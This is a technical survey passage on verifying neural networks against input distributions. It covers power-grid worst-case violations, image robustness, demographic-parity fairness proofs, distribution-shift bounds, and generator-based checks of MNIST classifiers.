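The worst cases lie at the edges of the permitted range, where random samples hardly ever fall. If 99 demands are independent and uniformly distributed, the chance that they all fall within a tenth of their range from one particular combination of extremes is $10^{-99}$. If the 20,000 test samples are independent, the $3/n$ rule suggests that at most about 0.015% of sets of demands drawn in the same way cause a larger violation than any in the test. An overload of 510.8 MW is therefore possible but extremely unlikely under the distribution that produced the samples, and an operator who doesn't trust that distribution needs to know the worst case.

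When Venzke and colleagues trained a network on the full range of demands but then allowed only demands between 68% and 92% of their maximum, the worst cases in three grids fell to less than a fifth of their previous values. They recommend training on a wider range than the network will be used on. But the narrower guarantee holds only if every demand stays within the narrower range. If 99 demands were independent and uniform over the full range, the chance of that would be about $10^{-22}$.

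The program can also include the conditions that define the optimal solution, to bound how far the prediction is from the optimum. For the grid with 118 nodes, solving the program took 25.6 minutes and showed that the neural network's cost exceeds the optimum by at most 1.6% (the estimate from the samples was 0.2%). The solver did not finish within three hours for larger grids.

To reduce the number of binary variables, Venzke and colleagues fixed the 56.5% of neurons that were always on or always off in their samples. They did not prove that these neurons never switch elsewhere, which leaves a gap in the proof. Fixing a neuron's binary variable excludes any demand at which that neuron would switch, so the solver may have searched only part of the range. The violations it found are real, but the worst case could be larger, and the certificate that no line is overloaded in the 57-node grid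 depends on the fixed neurons never switching. Fixing only neurons whose bounds prove they are always on or always off, as Tjeng and colleagues do, would close the gap.

### From exact maxima to bounds in training

Later researchers tried to reduce the worst case as well as measure it. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added physical equations to training and obtained smaller worst-case violations than with conventional networks.

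Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, move to the full AC equations and to grids with up to 793 nodes. Products of voltages and currents make the mixed-integer program quadratic and usually intractable, so the researchers use CROWN instead. During training, they compute upper bounds on the worst violations and penalise the network for them. Afterwards, they run α,β-CROWN in a binary search for the smallest violation limit it can prove. If the verifier times out on a limit, they keep the last proved one, so the result is always a valid upper bound.

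This training reduced the proved bound on generator violations from 3,820 to 4.66 units for a network that predicts all voltages in the 793-node grid. In the 57-node grid, it reduced the bound on line overloads from 10.96 to zero. The largest generator violation among the 5,000 test samples for the 793-node grid was about 0.75 units with or without this training.

These figures are upper bounds on the worst case, whereas Venzke and colleagues computed exact maxima. If one unit is 100 MW, as is usual in such test grids, 3,820 units would be almost 30 times the grid's total demand, so most of that figure must come from the looseness of the bound. The new training made the network easier to verify, but it is unclear how much it lowered the true worst case.

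The samples also differ from the verified region. The sampled demands are correlated, as in a real grid, where a cold evening raises nearly all of them together. The proof covers every combination of demands, including some neighbourhoods at full demand and the rest at the minimum.

### Images that nobody will ever see

The unrealistic part of the domain is much larger for images. An MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube, and almost all of the cube is visual noise. The boxes of radius 0.1 around all 70,000 MNIST images together fill less than one part in $10^{543}$ of it. A worst case over the cube is therefore quite likely to be an image that no camera or scanner will ever produce.

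Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they verified a driving network over all possible pixel values. The verifier always found counterexamples, and experts rejected them because they looked nothing like a road. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge the objection but reply that restricting the program to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist, and that a guarantee for all images includes the meaningful ones.

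The confidence threshold makes global robustness possible by removing inputs near the border between two classes, but it does not remove noise, which a network can classify with high confidence. In the MNIST network with 550 neurons, the most confidently classified real digit reaches only 30% of the highest possible confidence, so the inputs with the highest confidence are not in the dataset.

Including meaningless images can also make the bound higher than necessary for real ones. For the network with 2,077 neurons, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen placed the black square on each of 70,000 dataset images. The highest confidence at which the square changed the label was 5% of the maximum, compared with 18–19% over the whole cube. A 5% threshold might be enough for real digits, but only the higher threshold has been proved sufficient.

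### Verifying only the activations seen in data

Cheng and colleagues propose to describe realistic inputs by what happens inside the network. Their case was a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. No one can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, and the network was too large for exact verification. Their method works as follows:

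1. Choose a layer close to the output and record the values of its neurons for all training images.
2. Train a small second network to recognise from these values whether the road bends to the right.
3. For each neuron, take the smallest and largest recorded value as its permitted range.
4. Use a mixed-integer program to search these ranges for values at which the second network reports a right bend and the main network steers far left.
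5. In use, check for every image whether the neurons stay within their ranges, and raise a warning if they don't.

The program contains only the last few layers, so its size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or earlier layers. If it finds no such values, the proof holds for every image that passes the check, realistic or not. Ranges alone often allowed too many combinations of neuron values, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

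With data from a section of a German motorway, they proved the statement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight ahead in a right bend, and they suspected a flaw in the network itself. For some conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than guessing, probably because the last layers no longer contained that information.

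The proof does not cover right bends that the second network misses. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that an image shows a right bend and the second network fails to recognise it. Then the probability of a violation without a warning is at most $\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the input distribution and can be estimated from labelled images. If the second network misses no right bend in 3,000 new images, $\gamma$ is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence. The share of images that trigger a warning can be estimated in the same way, without labels. This share also has to be low, because a check that warned on every tenth image would be useless in a car even if the proof were correct.

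### From a worst case to a share of inputs

A sample can do the same for VHAGaR. Suppose we have an upper bound $\delta_c$ for each class $c$, valid against all wrong labels:

1. Draw $n$ new inputs from the distribution of interest.
2. Run the network once on each and note its class $c$ and its confidence.
3. Count the inputs whose confidence is at most $\delta_c$.
4. Compute an upper confidence limit on their share in the whole distribution.

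Every input above its threshold is robust, so the share of non-robust inputs cannot exceed this limit. For example, if 1,200 of 10,000 new digits fall below their thresholds, then with 95% confidence at most about 12.5% of all digits from the same source are non-robust. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tables give only the highest confidence in the dataset, not the share of images above the bound, so the limit is unknown for their networks. Where the bound exceeds the highest confidence, every image falls below it and the result is useless.

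The toy classifier's threshold is 0.1. If $x$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$, 20% of inputs have a confidence of at most 0.1. If $x$ has the density $1 - |x|$ instead, 16% do. The threshold stays the same because the mixed-integer program did not use the distribution. After a distribution shift, re-estimating this percentage requires only a new sample of inputs, without labels, because the network computes the confidence.

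Every input below the threshold is non-robust in the toy classifier, but many will be robust in a real network, so the limit of 12.5% may be far too pessimistic. Running an exact verifier on the sampled images gives a better estimate. Only the 1,200 images below the threshold need the verifier, which reduces the computation.

The individual certificates are also useful because a system can reject or double-check any input that falls below the threshold. Tobler and colleagues wrote such a check for networks trained to be globally robust. It certifies each output as the network produces it, and they used the verification language Dafny to prove the program correct.

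For power grids, the sample would be recorded demands. If all $n$ independent records lie within the narrower range of 68% to 92%, then with 95% confidence at most about $3/n$ of future demands fall outside it, and the smaller worst-case violation applies to the rest. But demands in consecutive hours are far from independent, so a year of hourly records provides much less evidence than 8,760 independent observations would.

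## Income prediction: a fairness proof that depends on a model of the population

The worst-case guarantees for image classifiers and power grids hold for every input, so they need no input distribution. Dependency fairness has the same form, requiring that two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision. However, as Boetius and colleagues point out, a network that never receives the attribute satisfies this property trivially, even when its other inputs carry much of the same information.

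Fairness between groups is about how often the members of each group get a favourable decision, and this depends on who applies. The best-known property of this kind, demographic parity, compares the rates in two groups:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged}]}{\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged}]} \ge \gamma.$$

A common threshold is $\gamma = 0.8$. If a bank's network approves 50% of men, it must approve at least 40% of women. Whether the network meets this threshold is undefined without an input distribution.

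### Bounding the ratio

A verifier can rewrite the ratio with four ordinary probabilities. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a random person is disadvantaged and gets a yes, and $p_2$ the probability that the person is disadvantaged. Let $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the same for the advantaged group. Then the ratio is

$$R = \frac{p_1/p_2}{p_3/p_4} = \frac{p_1\,p_4}{p_2\,p_3}.$$

The box-splitting algorithm used for ACAS Xu can compute bounds $\ell_i \le p_i \le u_i$ for each of the four. Since they are all positive, interval arithmetic gives

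$$\frac{\ell_1\,\ell_4}{u_2\,u_3} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{u_1\,u_4}{\ell_2\,\ell_3}.$$

Suppose each group makes up exactly half the population, so $p_2 = p_4 = 0.5$, and the threshold for demographic parity is 0.8. After some splitting, $p_1$ lies between 0.15 and 0.19 and $p_3$ between 0.19 and 0.22. The ratio is then between 0.68 and 1, which is inconclusive because the range includes 0.8. Further splitting narrows the ranges to 0.17–0.18 and 0.20–0.21. The ratio is now between 0.81 and 0.90, which proves demographic parity, and the algorithm can stop.

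### FairSquare and the population model

*Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) proposed proving or disproving that a decision-making program is fair relative to a model of the population. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented FairSquare, the first verifier for such properties.

FairSquare takes two programs as input, a decision program and a population model that generates random applicants. In the paper's example, an applicant has an ethnicity, a college rank and some years of experience. The population model adds five to the college rank of every minority applicant, and a higher number is a worse rank. The decision program hires anyone from a top-five college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity, but FairSquare proved that it hires minority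 applicants at less than 0.9 times the rate of other applicants. When Albarghouthi and colleagues gave experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio of the two hiring rates was above 0.9.

To find these bounds, FairSquare translates both programs into a logical formula whose solutions are all the random draws that lead to a given outcome, such as a minority applicant being hired. An SMT solver (a program that searches for solutions to formulas with arithmetic) then looks for a box that lies entirely inside this set. FairSquare enlarges the box as far as possible, adds its probability to the lower bound and excludes it from later searches. It finds the upper bound in the same way, using boxes outside the set. To find probable boxes first, FairSquare approximates each bell curve with a step function of five steps. This approximation only directs the search, so a poor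 one slows FairSquare down but cannot make the bounds wrong.

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested 13 programs that predict whether a person has a high income, including three neural networks with one or two hidden neurons. They paired each program with each of three population models fitted to the same income data and used a threshold of 0.85. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 resulting problems within its time limits, finding 21 fair and 11 unfair.

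Whether a program was fair depended largely on the population model. In the first model, all attributes are independent, so a program that does not read a person's sex selects men and women at the same rate. FairSquare reached a verdict on 11 programs under this model, and all 11 were fair. The second model is a Bayesian network, which describes each attribute by its distribution given the values of a few others, so sex can be related to education or age. Under this model, six of the same 11 programs were unfair.

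Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, checked the same property by random sampling, using their program VeriFair. They acknowledge that FairSquare has the stronger guarantee in theory, because it never gives a wrong answer, but they set VeriFair's error parameters so low that the difference hardly matters in practice.

Boetius and colleagues ran their own algorithm and FairSquare on the three neural networks, using the same computer. They also checked a version of the property that counts only people aged 18 or over, which brought the total to 18 problems. Their algorithm solved all 18 and FairSquare solved 14. On those 14, their algorithm took a median of 4 seconds and at most 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and at most 657. The new algorithm is faster mainly because it bounds the network with CROWN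 on many boxes at once, whereas FairSquare needs a slow solver call for each new box.

The networks were proved fair in all 18 problems. However, the normal distributions in the population models gave some probability to impossible values such as negative ages. When Boetius and colleagues truncated the distributions to exclude these values, the largest network was unfair in three of its six problems, and a fourth reached the time limit. The original proofs were still valid for the untruncated distributions.

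### Census data with up to 2.4 billion possible people

To test their algorithm on harder problems, Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome from US census data for 2018. It covers 102,621 people over 16 who had a job and some income. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The first of its eight versions uses only the person's sex, and each later version adds one variable. Each version has a network with one layer of ten neurons, and the property to verify is demographic parity between women and men.

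| Inputs | Variable added | Possible inputs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sex | 2 | 16 s | Unfair |
| 2 | Class of work | 16 | 41 s | Unfair |
| 3 | Education | 382 | 121 s | Unfair |
| 4 | Weekly working hours | 38,000 | 219 s | Unfair |
| 5 | Marital status | 190,000 | 367 s | Unfair |
| 6 | Race | 1.7 million | 675 s | Unfair |
| 7 | Relationship in household | 31 million | 1,314 s | Unfair |
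| 8 | Age | 2.4 billion | Over 1 hour | Undecided |

Since every variable has finitely many values, one could also run the network on every possible input and add up the probabilities. This was faster with up to three variables, but box splitting was faster with four or more, because a single bound can settle a whole box of inputs. From four to seven variables, the number of possible inputs grows about 800-fold, while box splitting's running time grows only sixfold.

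With four variables, Boetius and colleagues also tried networks with up to 10,000 neurons or up to ten layers, and these took about as long to verify as the small one. This is only weak evidence that large networks in general can be verified as quickly, because the bigger networks predicted no better than the small one, so the border between their two decisions was probably no more complicated.

The ratios also seem to be far below the threshold of 0.8, which makes the problems easier because loose bounds are enough to show that the ratios fall below it. The first network's only input is a person's sex, and it predicts a high income for every man and no woman, so its ratio is zero. For the network with seven inputs, the published accuracy figures imply that it predicts a high income for about 21% of the women and 44% of the men in the test set, a ratio of about 0.47.

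"Unfair" here means only that the ratio is below the threshold. In the test set, about 28% of women and 44% of men earn more than $50,000, so a network that made no mistakes would have a ratio of about 0.64 and would also fail at 0.8. Some people would conclude that such a network should not set salaries, because it would perpetuate an existing inequality, and others that demographic parity is the wrong test for a prediction. A verifier cannot settle this, and Albarghouthi and colleagues explicitly take no side in the debate over definitions of fairness.

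### How far the fitted distribution is from real people

The results in the table are exact for a Bayesian network that Boetius and colleagues fitted to all 102,621 people. For example, they copied the frequencies of education levels from the data for each combination of sex and race. They modeled age as a mixture of four bell curves, but used only three age groups where age influences another variable, such as marital status.

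The fit has a sampling error because each frequency comes from a limited number of people. If the data contain 50 women of some race and ten of them have a degree, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 9% to 31%. More data would shrink this error but would not remove the fit's structural error, which arises because the Bayesian network leaves out some dependences between variables to keep its tables small. A full table would need an entry for each of the 2.4 billion combinations, and 102,621 people can fill at most 0.004% of them.

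Boetius and colleagues compared samples from the Bayesian network with the data. The distributions of individual variables and the correlations between pairs matched reasonably well. But a model can match both perfectly and still have a large error. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips and that $C$ is 1 exactly when $A$ and $B$ differ. Any two of the three are independent, so a model with three independent coins reproduces the distribution of each variable and every pairwise correlation, but it gives a total probability of one half to combinations that never occur.

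MiniACSIncome may contain a real example. Two of the larger four-input networks, with 2,000 and 3,000 neurons, were verified as fair, but their accuracy figures imply ratios of only about 0.59 and 0.66 on the test set. That set contains some 31,000 people, too many for chance to explain the gap to 0.8. Boetius and colleagues do not state the threshold for this benchmark. If it was 0.8, these two networks satisfy demographic parity under the Bayesian network but violate it in the data the Bayesian network was fitted to. A lower threshold would also explain the results.

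Anyone with a random sample of real people can avoid this problem by running the network on the sample. For the seven-input network, the ratio of 0.47 has a sampling error of about ±0.02, and it does not depend on a fitted distribution. So when the distribution comes from data, the proof adds little to what the same data show directly.

A proof is more useful when the distribution describes people nobody can sample, such as the applicants expected after a change in the law. For real audits, Boetius and colleagues recommend that domain experts construct the distribution instead of fitting it to the network's training data. They also suggest that an auditor could choose an unfavourable distribution.

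### Two rules for transferring a proof

Even a population model that fits the 2018 census perfectly describes only the people of 2018, and wages and working hours have changed since then. If we assume a limit on the size of this distribution shift, we can calculate how much of a proof's guarantee still holds.

Let $P$ be the distribution in the proof, $Q$ the real one, and $V$ the set of inputs that violate the property. If $d$ is the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the probability of a violation cannot differ between them by more than $d$, so

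$$Q(V) \le P(V) + d.$$

The second rule already served for ACAS Xu, where $P$ was uniform, but it holds for any $P$. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, and $p$ and $q$ are the two densities, then

$$Q(V) = \int_V q(x)\,dx \;\le\; \int_V c\,p(x)\,dx = c\,P(V).$$

With discrete inputs, a sum replaces the integral. If the proved violation probability is 0.1%, the real one is at most 5.1% when $d$ is 5%, and at most 0.3% when $c$ is 3. Neither rule can be improved without further information, because the extra 5% could consist entirely of violating inputs, and the inputs that became three times as likely could be exactly those in $V$.

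The additive rule is of little use for rare failures, because the bound is never lower than $d$. To keep the bound below 0.2%, the two distributions would have to agree to within 0.1 percentage points on every event. The multiplicative rule keeps a small probability small even when the shift is large. With $c = 3$, for example, the total variation distance can be as high as two thirds.

However, the multiplicative rule requires $P$ to give some probability to everything that can happen. If a table in a Bayesian network simply copies observed frequencies, a category that nobody in the relevant part of the sample had gets a probability of zero. A single real person in that category then makes $c$ infinite. Combining the rules avoids this problem. If inputs that exceed the limit $c$ make up at most a share $s$ of the real distribution, then

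$$Q(V) \le c\,P(V) + s.$$

With $c = 3$ and $s = 0.05\%$, the bound is 0.35%.

It is hard to justify a value for $d$ or $c$. If there are billions of possible inputs, no realistic sample can establish a small $d$ without strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution. The limit $c$ is even harder to check, because it applies to every combination, including those that occur once in a million people. A developer can still use the rules to calculate how large a shift would be acceptable. If the acceptable violation probability is 1% and the proved one is 0.1%, the guarantee still holds under any shift in which no input becomes more than ten times as likely. Experts can then discuss whether a larger shift is plausible.

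### Why small groups are harder

Demographic parity is more sensitive to $d$ than a violation probability is, because each group's rate of favourable decisions is a joint probability divided by the group's share of the population, $\pi$. A shift of $d$ can therefore change that rate by up to $d/\pi$.

Suppose that a network approves 40% of both groups, so the proved ratio is 1. The assumed group sizes are correct, but $d = 2\%$, and the whole difference consists of approved members of the disadvantaged group who are in reality rejected. The result then depends on the size of this group:

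| Share of population | Approved and disadvantaged, assumed | Real | Real approval rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 36% | 0.9 |
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The same error that hardly matters for women can make a proof about a small ethnic minority worthless.

The multiplicative rule does not depend on the size of the group. If every type of person within each group is at most $c$ times and at least $1/c$ times as likely as assumed, each approval rate changes by at most a factor of $c$, and their ratio by at most a factor of $c^2$. With $c = 1.1$, a proved ratio of 1 cannot fall below 0.82. But a small group provides less data to justify the choice of $c$.

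Sampling has a similar problem. VeriFair draws people at random and discards those outside the group, so it needs about 100 draws for each member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. Draws from a population model only take computing time, but a survey would need an interview for each one.

### Probability boxes

The transfer rules correct a proof after it is finished. A verifier can also work with a whole family of distributions from the start, as several recent methods do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop on AI safety research, lists safety under distribution shift as a promising research direction.

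One way to describe a family is a probability box, or p-box. It consists of two curves, and it contains every distribution whose cumulative distribution function $F$ lies between them. (The value $F(x)$ is the probability of a number no larger than $x$.) Data lead naturally to a p-box. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the cumulative function of $n$ independent observations is everywhere within

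$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one, with confidence $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 738 observations give a margin of 0.05. If the 102,621 people in the census data were independent draws, the margin would be about 0.004.

For the toy network $y = |x|$, suppose $x$ appears to be uniform on $[-1, 1]$, but its cumulative distribution function $F$ may differ from the uniform one by up to 0.05. The probability that $y \le 0.6$ is $F(0.6) - F(-0.6)$, which is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ under the uniform distribution. Each term may be off by 0.05, so the p-box guarantees a probability between 0.5 and 0.7.

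For a larger network, a verifier has to pass the p-box through the layers. Set-based methods first replace the p-box with a list of intervals, each with a probability but no information about how that probability is spread within the interval. They then bound the network's output for each interval and add up the probabilities as in box splitting.

When the toy network's input range was cut into quarters, box splitting could only show that the probability of $y \le 0.6$ is between 0.5 and 1. This range holds for every distribution that gives each quarter a probability of 0.25. No method could give a narrower range for all of them, because some put the probability of the two outer quarters at $\pm 0.5$ and others put it at $\pm 1$.

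In real networks, the bounds are usually wider than the family requires, because interval methods also lose information between layers. Chwiałkowski and colleagues instead pass sample points through the network. They choose points that cover the p-box and prove that the outputs accurately represent the true uncertainty if the covering is dense enough, with a bound on the remaining error. On the ACAS Xu networks, they used this method as a standalone verifier and to estimate how much of the width in the set-based bounds is unnecessary. Dense coverings take much more computation as the number of inputs grows. A grid with 20 points per input has 3.2 million points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 25.6 billion for eight inputs.

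### When the dependence between inputs is uncertain

A p-box for each input does not describe how the inputs depend on each other. Suppose two inputs each have a 10% chance of being unusually high. The chance that both are high is 1% if they are independent, 10% if they are always high together, and zero if they are never high together.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) allow for uncertainty about the distribution of each input and about the dependence between inputs. They describe each input by a list of intervals, each with a range of possible probabilities. For example, if each quarter of the toy network's input range has a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, the two inner quarters together have a probability of at least 0.4, so $y \le 0.6$ also has a probability of at least 0.4.

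They describe the dependence with a copula. For two inputs, the copula $C(u, v)$ is the probability that the first input lies in the lowest share $u$ of its distribution and the second in the lowest share $v$ of its own. The probability that both inputs are in their top 10% is then

$$1 - C(0.9, 1) - C(1, 0.9) + C(0.9, 0.9) = C(0.9, 0.9) - 0.8,$$

because $C(0.9, 1)$ and $C(1, 0.9)$ are always 0.9. If we know nothing about the dependence, $C(0.9, 0.9)$ can be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, which gives the range from zero to 10% again. If we know that it is between 0.80 and 0.82, the probability is at most 2%.

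An imprecise copula consists of a lower and an upper limit for $C$. For a lower bound on the probability of a box, the method uses the lower limit wherever $C$ has a plus sign and the upper limit wherever it has a minus sign. For an upper bound, it swaps the two limits. It computes new intervals and a new imprecise copula after each layer, so it also tracks the dependence that the network creates when several neurons share inputs. The final bounds hold for every joint distribution that fits the description.

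This generality makes the bounds looser and also increases the computation required. When a neuron adds several inputs, each combination of their intervals produces a new interval, so five inputs with ten intervals each produce 100,000 intervals.

The looseness could be severe for demographic parity, because the property depends entirely on how group membership is related to the other inputs. If half the population are women and 30% of people have a degree, anywhere from 0% to 60% of women could have one. The census could supply a narrow p-box for each variable, but without further limits on how the variables are related, a proof would have to cover both a population in which no woman has a degree and one in which no man does.

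### Starting positions of simulated robots

*Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (Dutta, Caprio and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that are too complicated to encode in a verifier, such as a simulated robot with a learned controller. The input is the robot's starting state, and a simulation returns a score for how well the robot did. The aim is to find a score that the robot reaches with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$ for every distribution of starting states in some family.

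The method replaces the simulator with several neural networks that learn to predict the score. Dutta and colleagues call this group an imprecise neural network. The highest prediction serves as an upper estimate of the score and the lowest as a lower estimate. Where they are far apart, the networks have probably seen too few examples. The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate the robot from some random starting states and train the networks on the scores.
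2. Use the verifier Sherlock, which combines a mixed-integer program with a gradient-based search, to find the starting state where the two estimates are furthest apart.
3. Run new simulations from random states in a small box around it and retrain the networks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Use Sherlock to find the smallest value of the lower estimate in the explored boxes, and subtract a safety margin $\lambda\beta$.

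The family consists of all distributions of the form $(1-\alpha)\tilde P + \alpha Q$, where $\tilde P$ is a mixture of uniform distributions over the explored boxes and $Q$ is any distribution. A share $\alpha$ of the starting states may therefore come from an unknown source.

The guarantee has the form of Markov's inequality, which implies that a nonnegative quantity exceeds $\lambda$ times its average with probability at most $1/\lambda$. So $\beta$ presumably stands for an average prediction error. The required margin is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate. A rate of 5% requires a margin of $20\beta$, and a rate of 0.1% requires $1{,}000\beta$, which may make the guaranteed score too low to be useful.

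Including the unknown source $Q$ also has drawbacks. If 0.1% of the starting states from $\tilde P$ lead to a bad score and $\alpha$ is 5%, up to about 5.1% of all starting states could lead to one, just as under the additive rule. If $\alpha$ is larger than $1/\lambda$, the guarantee can hold only if the robot also does well from states outside the explored boxes, where the networks' predictions are least reliable.

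In ten case studies with simulated robots, Dutta and colleagues found that their guarantees were more robust to distribution shift than those of conformal prediction, which assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Their method also scaled to more inputs than Gaussian processes. However, Sherlock's proofs apply to the networks that imitate the simulator. Extending the results to the simulated robot requires a statistical argument, and the guarantee does not cover differences between the simulation and a real robot.

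## Generated digits: using a second network as the input distribution

No formula gives the probability of a particular handwritten seven, whereas a census can supply the frequencies for a population model and engineers can measure a camera sensor's noise. Adding noise to test images produces a distribution that gives new digits almost no probability, and a proof over all possible images mostly covers images that look like static. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the distribution from data, using a second neural network that generates images.

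A generative model, or generator, is a network $G$ that turns a list of random numbers, the noise $z$, into an image. The noise usually consists of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Many of the generators below are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator is trained against another network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

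We can feed the generator's output directly into a classifier $C$. The joined network $C \circ G$ takes noise and returns a label. If $G_7$ generates sevens, the probability that the classifier misreads one is

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal N(0, I)}\left[\, C(G_7(z)) \ne 7 \,\right].$$

We know the distribution of $z$ exactly, and $C \circ G$ is just a longer network, so in principle the verifiers described so far can run on it.

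### Correct and robust on generated images

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, based two definitions on this idea. Both use a separate generator $G_c$ for each class $c$. A classifier is $\delta$-correct if, for every class,

$$\Pr_z\left[\, C(G_c(z)) = c \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

It is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robust if, for every class,

$$\Pr_z\left[\, C(G_c(z')) = c \;\text{ for all } z' \text{ with } \|z' - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

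The radius $\varepsilon$ limits the change to the noise rather than to the pixels. Fijalkow and Gupta argue that similar noise usually produces similar images, so this definition covers natural variations, such as a slightly wider loop in an eight. They checked this by changing the noise in small random steps and watching a generated eight change gradually.

A proof would need a bound on how fast the image can change as the noise changes. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes an upper bound on a generator's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs. If a classifier tolerates any change of size up to $r$ in the image $G(z)$, the joined network tolerates any change of size up to $r/L$ in the noise $z$.

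Fijalkow and Gupta propose estimating correctness by drawing random noise and counting the correct labels. For robustness, they would draw the noise the same way and run a local verifier on the joined network around each draw.

Fijalkow and Gupta first showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 correctly. All five rated 63 images "near-perfect", another 26 received at least one rating of "perturbed but clearly identifiable", and 8 were hard for at least one person to identify but were still identified correctly. The other 4 were "rubbish" or misidentified. (These counts add up to 101, so one must be off by one.) Fijalkow and Gupta conclude that a classifier should get at least 89% of this generator's images right, and 96% to match people.

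They then tested eight classifiers on two kinds of GAN. The simple GANs were trained on the standard MNIST training set, which has about 6,000 images per digit. The augmented GANs were trained on 24,000 images per digit, including rotated, sheared and shifted copies. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Classifier | Simple GANs | Augmented GANs | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training data | 98.89 | 92.82 | 99.79 |
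| Medium, standard training data | 99.15 | 93.16 | 99.76 |
| Large, standard training data | 99.38 | 93.80 | 99.80 |
| Small, augmented training data | 97.84 | 95.20 | 99.90 |
| Medium, augmented training data | 99.11 | 96.53 | 99.86 |
| Large, augmented training data | 99.25 | 97.66 | 99.84 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 98.87 | 93.17 | 99.60 |
| Defensive distillation | 99.64 | 94.78 | 99.17 |

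The eight classifiers have similar test scores, and ranking them by those scores can be misleading. The small classifier trained on augmented data has the best test score but the worst score on the simple GANs. The reverse is true of the classifier trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to make attacks harder.

The test scores are also suspiciously high. Fijalkow and Gupta cite scores just above 99.7% for leading convolutional networks, yet their small classifier reaches 99.90%. If some test images leaked into the training data, the true drop from real to generated images is smaller than the drop in the table.

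### Weak classifiers or illegible digits

A generated image can get a wrong label because the classifier made a mistake or because the generator produced an illegible digit. The human raters failed on 4 of 100 images, which is consistent with an illegibility rate of about 1% to 10% for the generator. All the error rates in the table are below 10%, so the human rating alone cannot rule out that illegible images caused every error.

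Comparing classifiers on the same generators is more informative. The large classifier with augmented training data gives the intended label to 97.66% of the augmented GANs' images, so at most about 2.3% seem impossible to recognize as the intended digit. The large classifier with standard training data mislabels 6.2% of these GANs' images. Most of the extra 3.9 points probably reflect real weaknesses in that classifier, because another network of the same size labels those images as intended.

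This argument isn't conclusive, because the better classifier and the augmented GANs learned from the same rotated and sheared digits. If shearing turned some sevens into shapes that people would read as ones, both networks would have learned to treat them as sevens. The drop also partly reflects a mismatch in training data. When the generators change from simple to augmented, the three standard classifiers lose 5.6 to 6.1 points, while the three trained on augmented data lose 1.6 to 2.6.

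Illegible images also limit what a proof can achieve. If 4% of a generator's sevens don't look like sevens, a classifier with a violation probability of 1% must be labeling most of those illegible images as sevens too.

Fijalkow and Gupta also tested how much the result depends on the generator. They split EMNIST, a larger collection with about 34,000 images of each digit, into two disjoint halves, trained a GAN on each with the same procedure, and used both GANs to evaluate several classifiers. The two GANs gave about the same results, which suggests that the particular training images matter little. But two generators with the same design, training procedure and source of data could easily miss the same kinds of digits, and the two GAN columns in the table show that the choice of generator can matter a great deal.

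### Why the robustness check had to wait

Fijalkow and Gupta never computed the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-robustness of a classifier. At the time, a local robustness check on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a decent estimate requires tens of thousands of checks. At one minute each, 10,000 checks take about a week, and the definition requires a separate estimate for each of the ten digits.

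The joined network is also almost seven times as large as the medium classifier. The generators had hidden layers of 256, 512, 1,024 and 784 neurons, and the medium classifier had layers of 64, 128 and 256.

Instead, they searched for counterexamples, pairs of noise vectors within $\varepsilon$ of each other whose images get different labels. They call these realistic adversarial examples. One method tried small random changes to the noise and kept the best, and the other followed the gradient of the joined network. Both found counterexamples in less than a minute, even against the classifier trained on adversarial examples.

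The number of checks is no longer the main obstacle. Kaulen showed this by running 60,000 of them with α,β-CROWN, though on classifiers that did not take their input from a generator.

### Carrying a path through the generator

The first layer of the toy network can illustrate a difficulty that the generator itself causes. Suppose this layer is a generator that turns the noise $x$, uniform on $[-1, 1]$, into an image with two pixels, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. At least one pixel is always black. We want to prove that the two pixels are never both brighter than 0.25.

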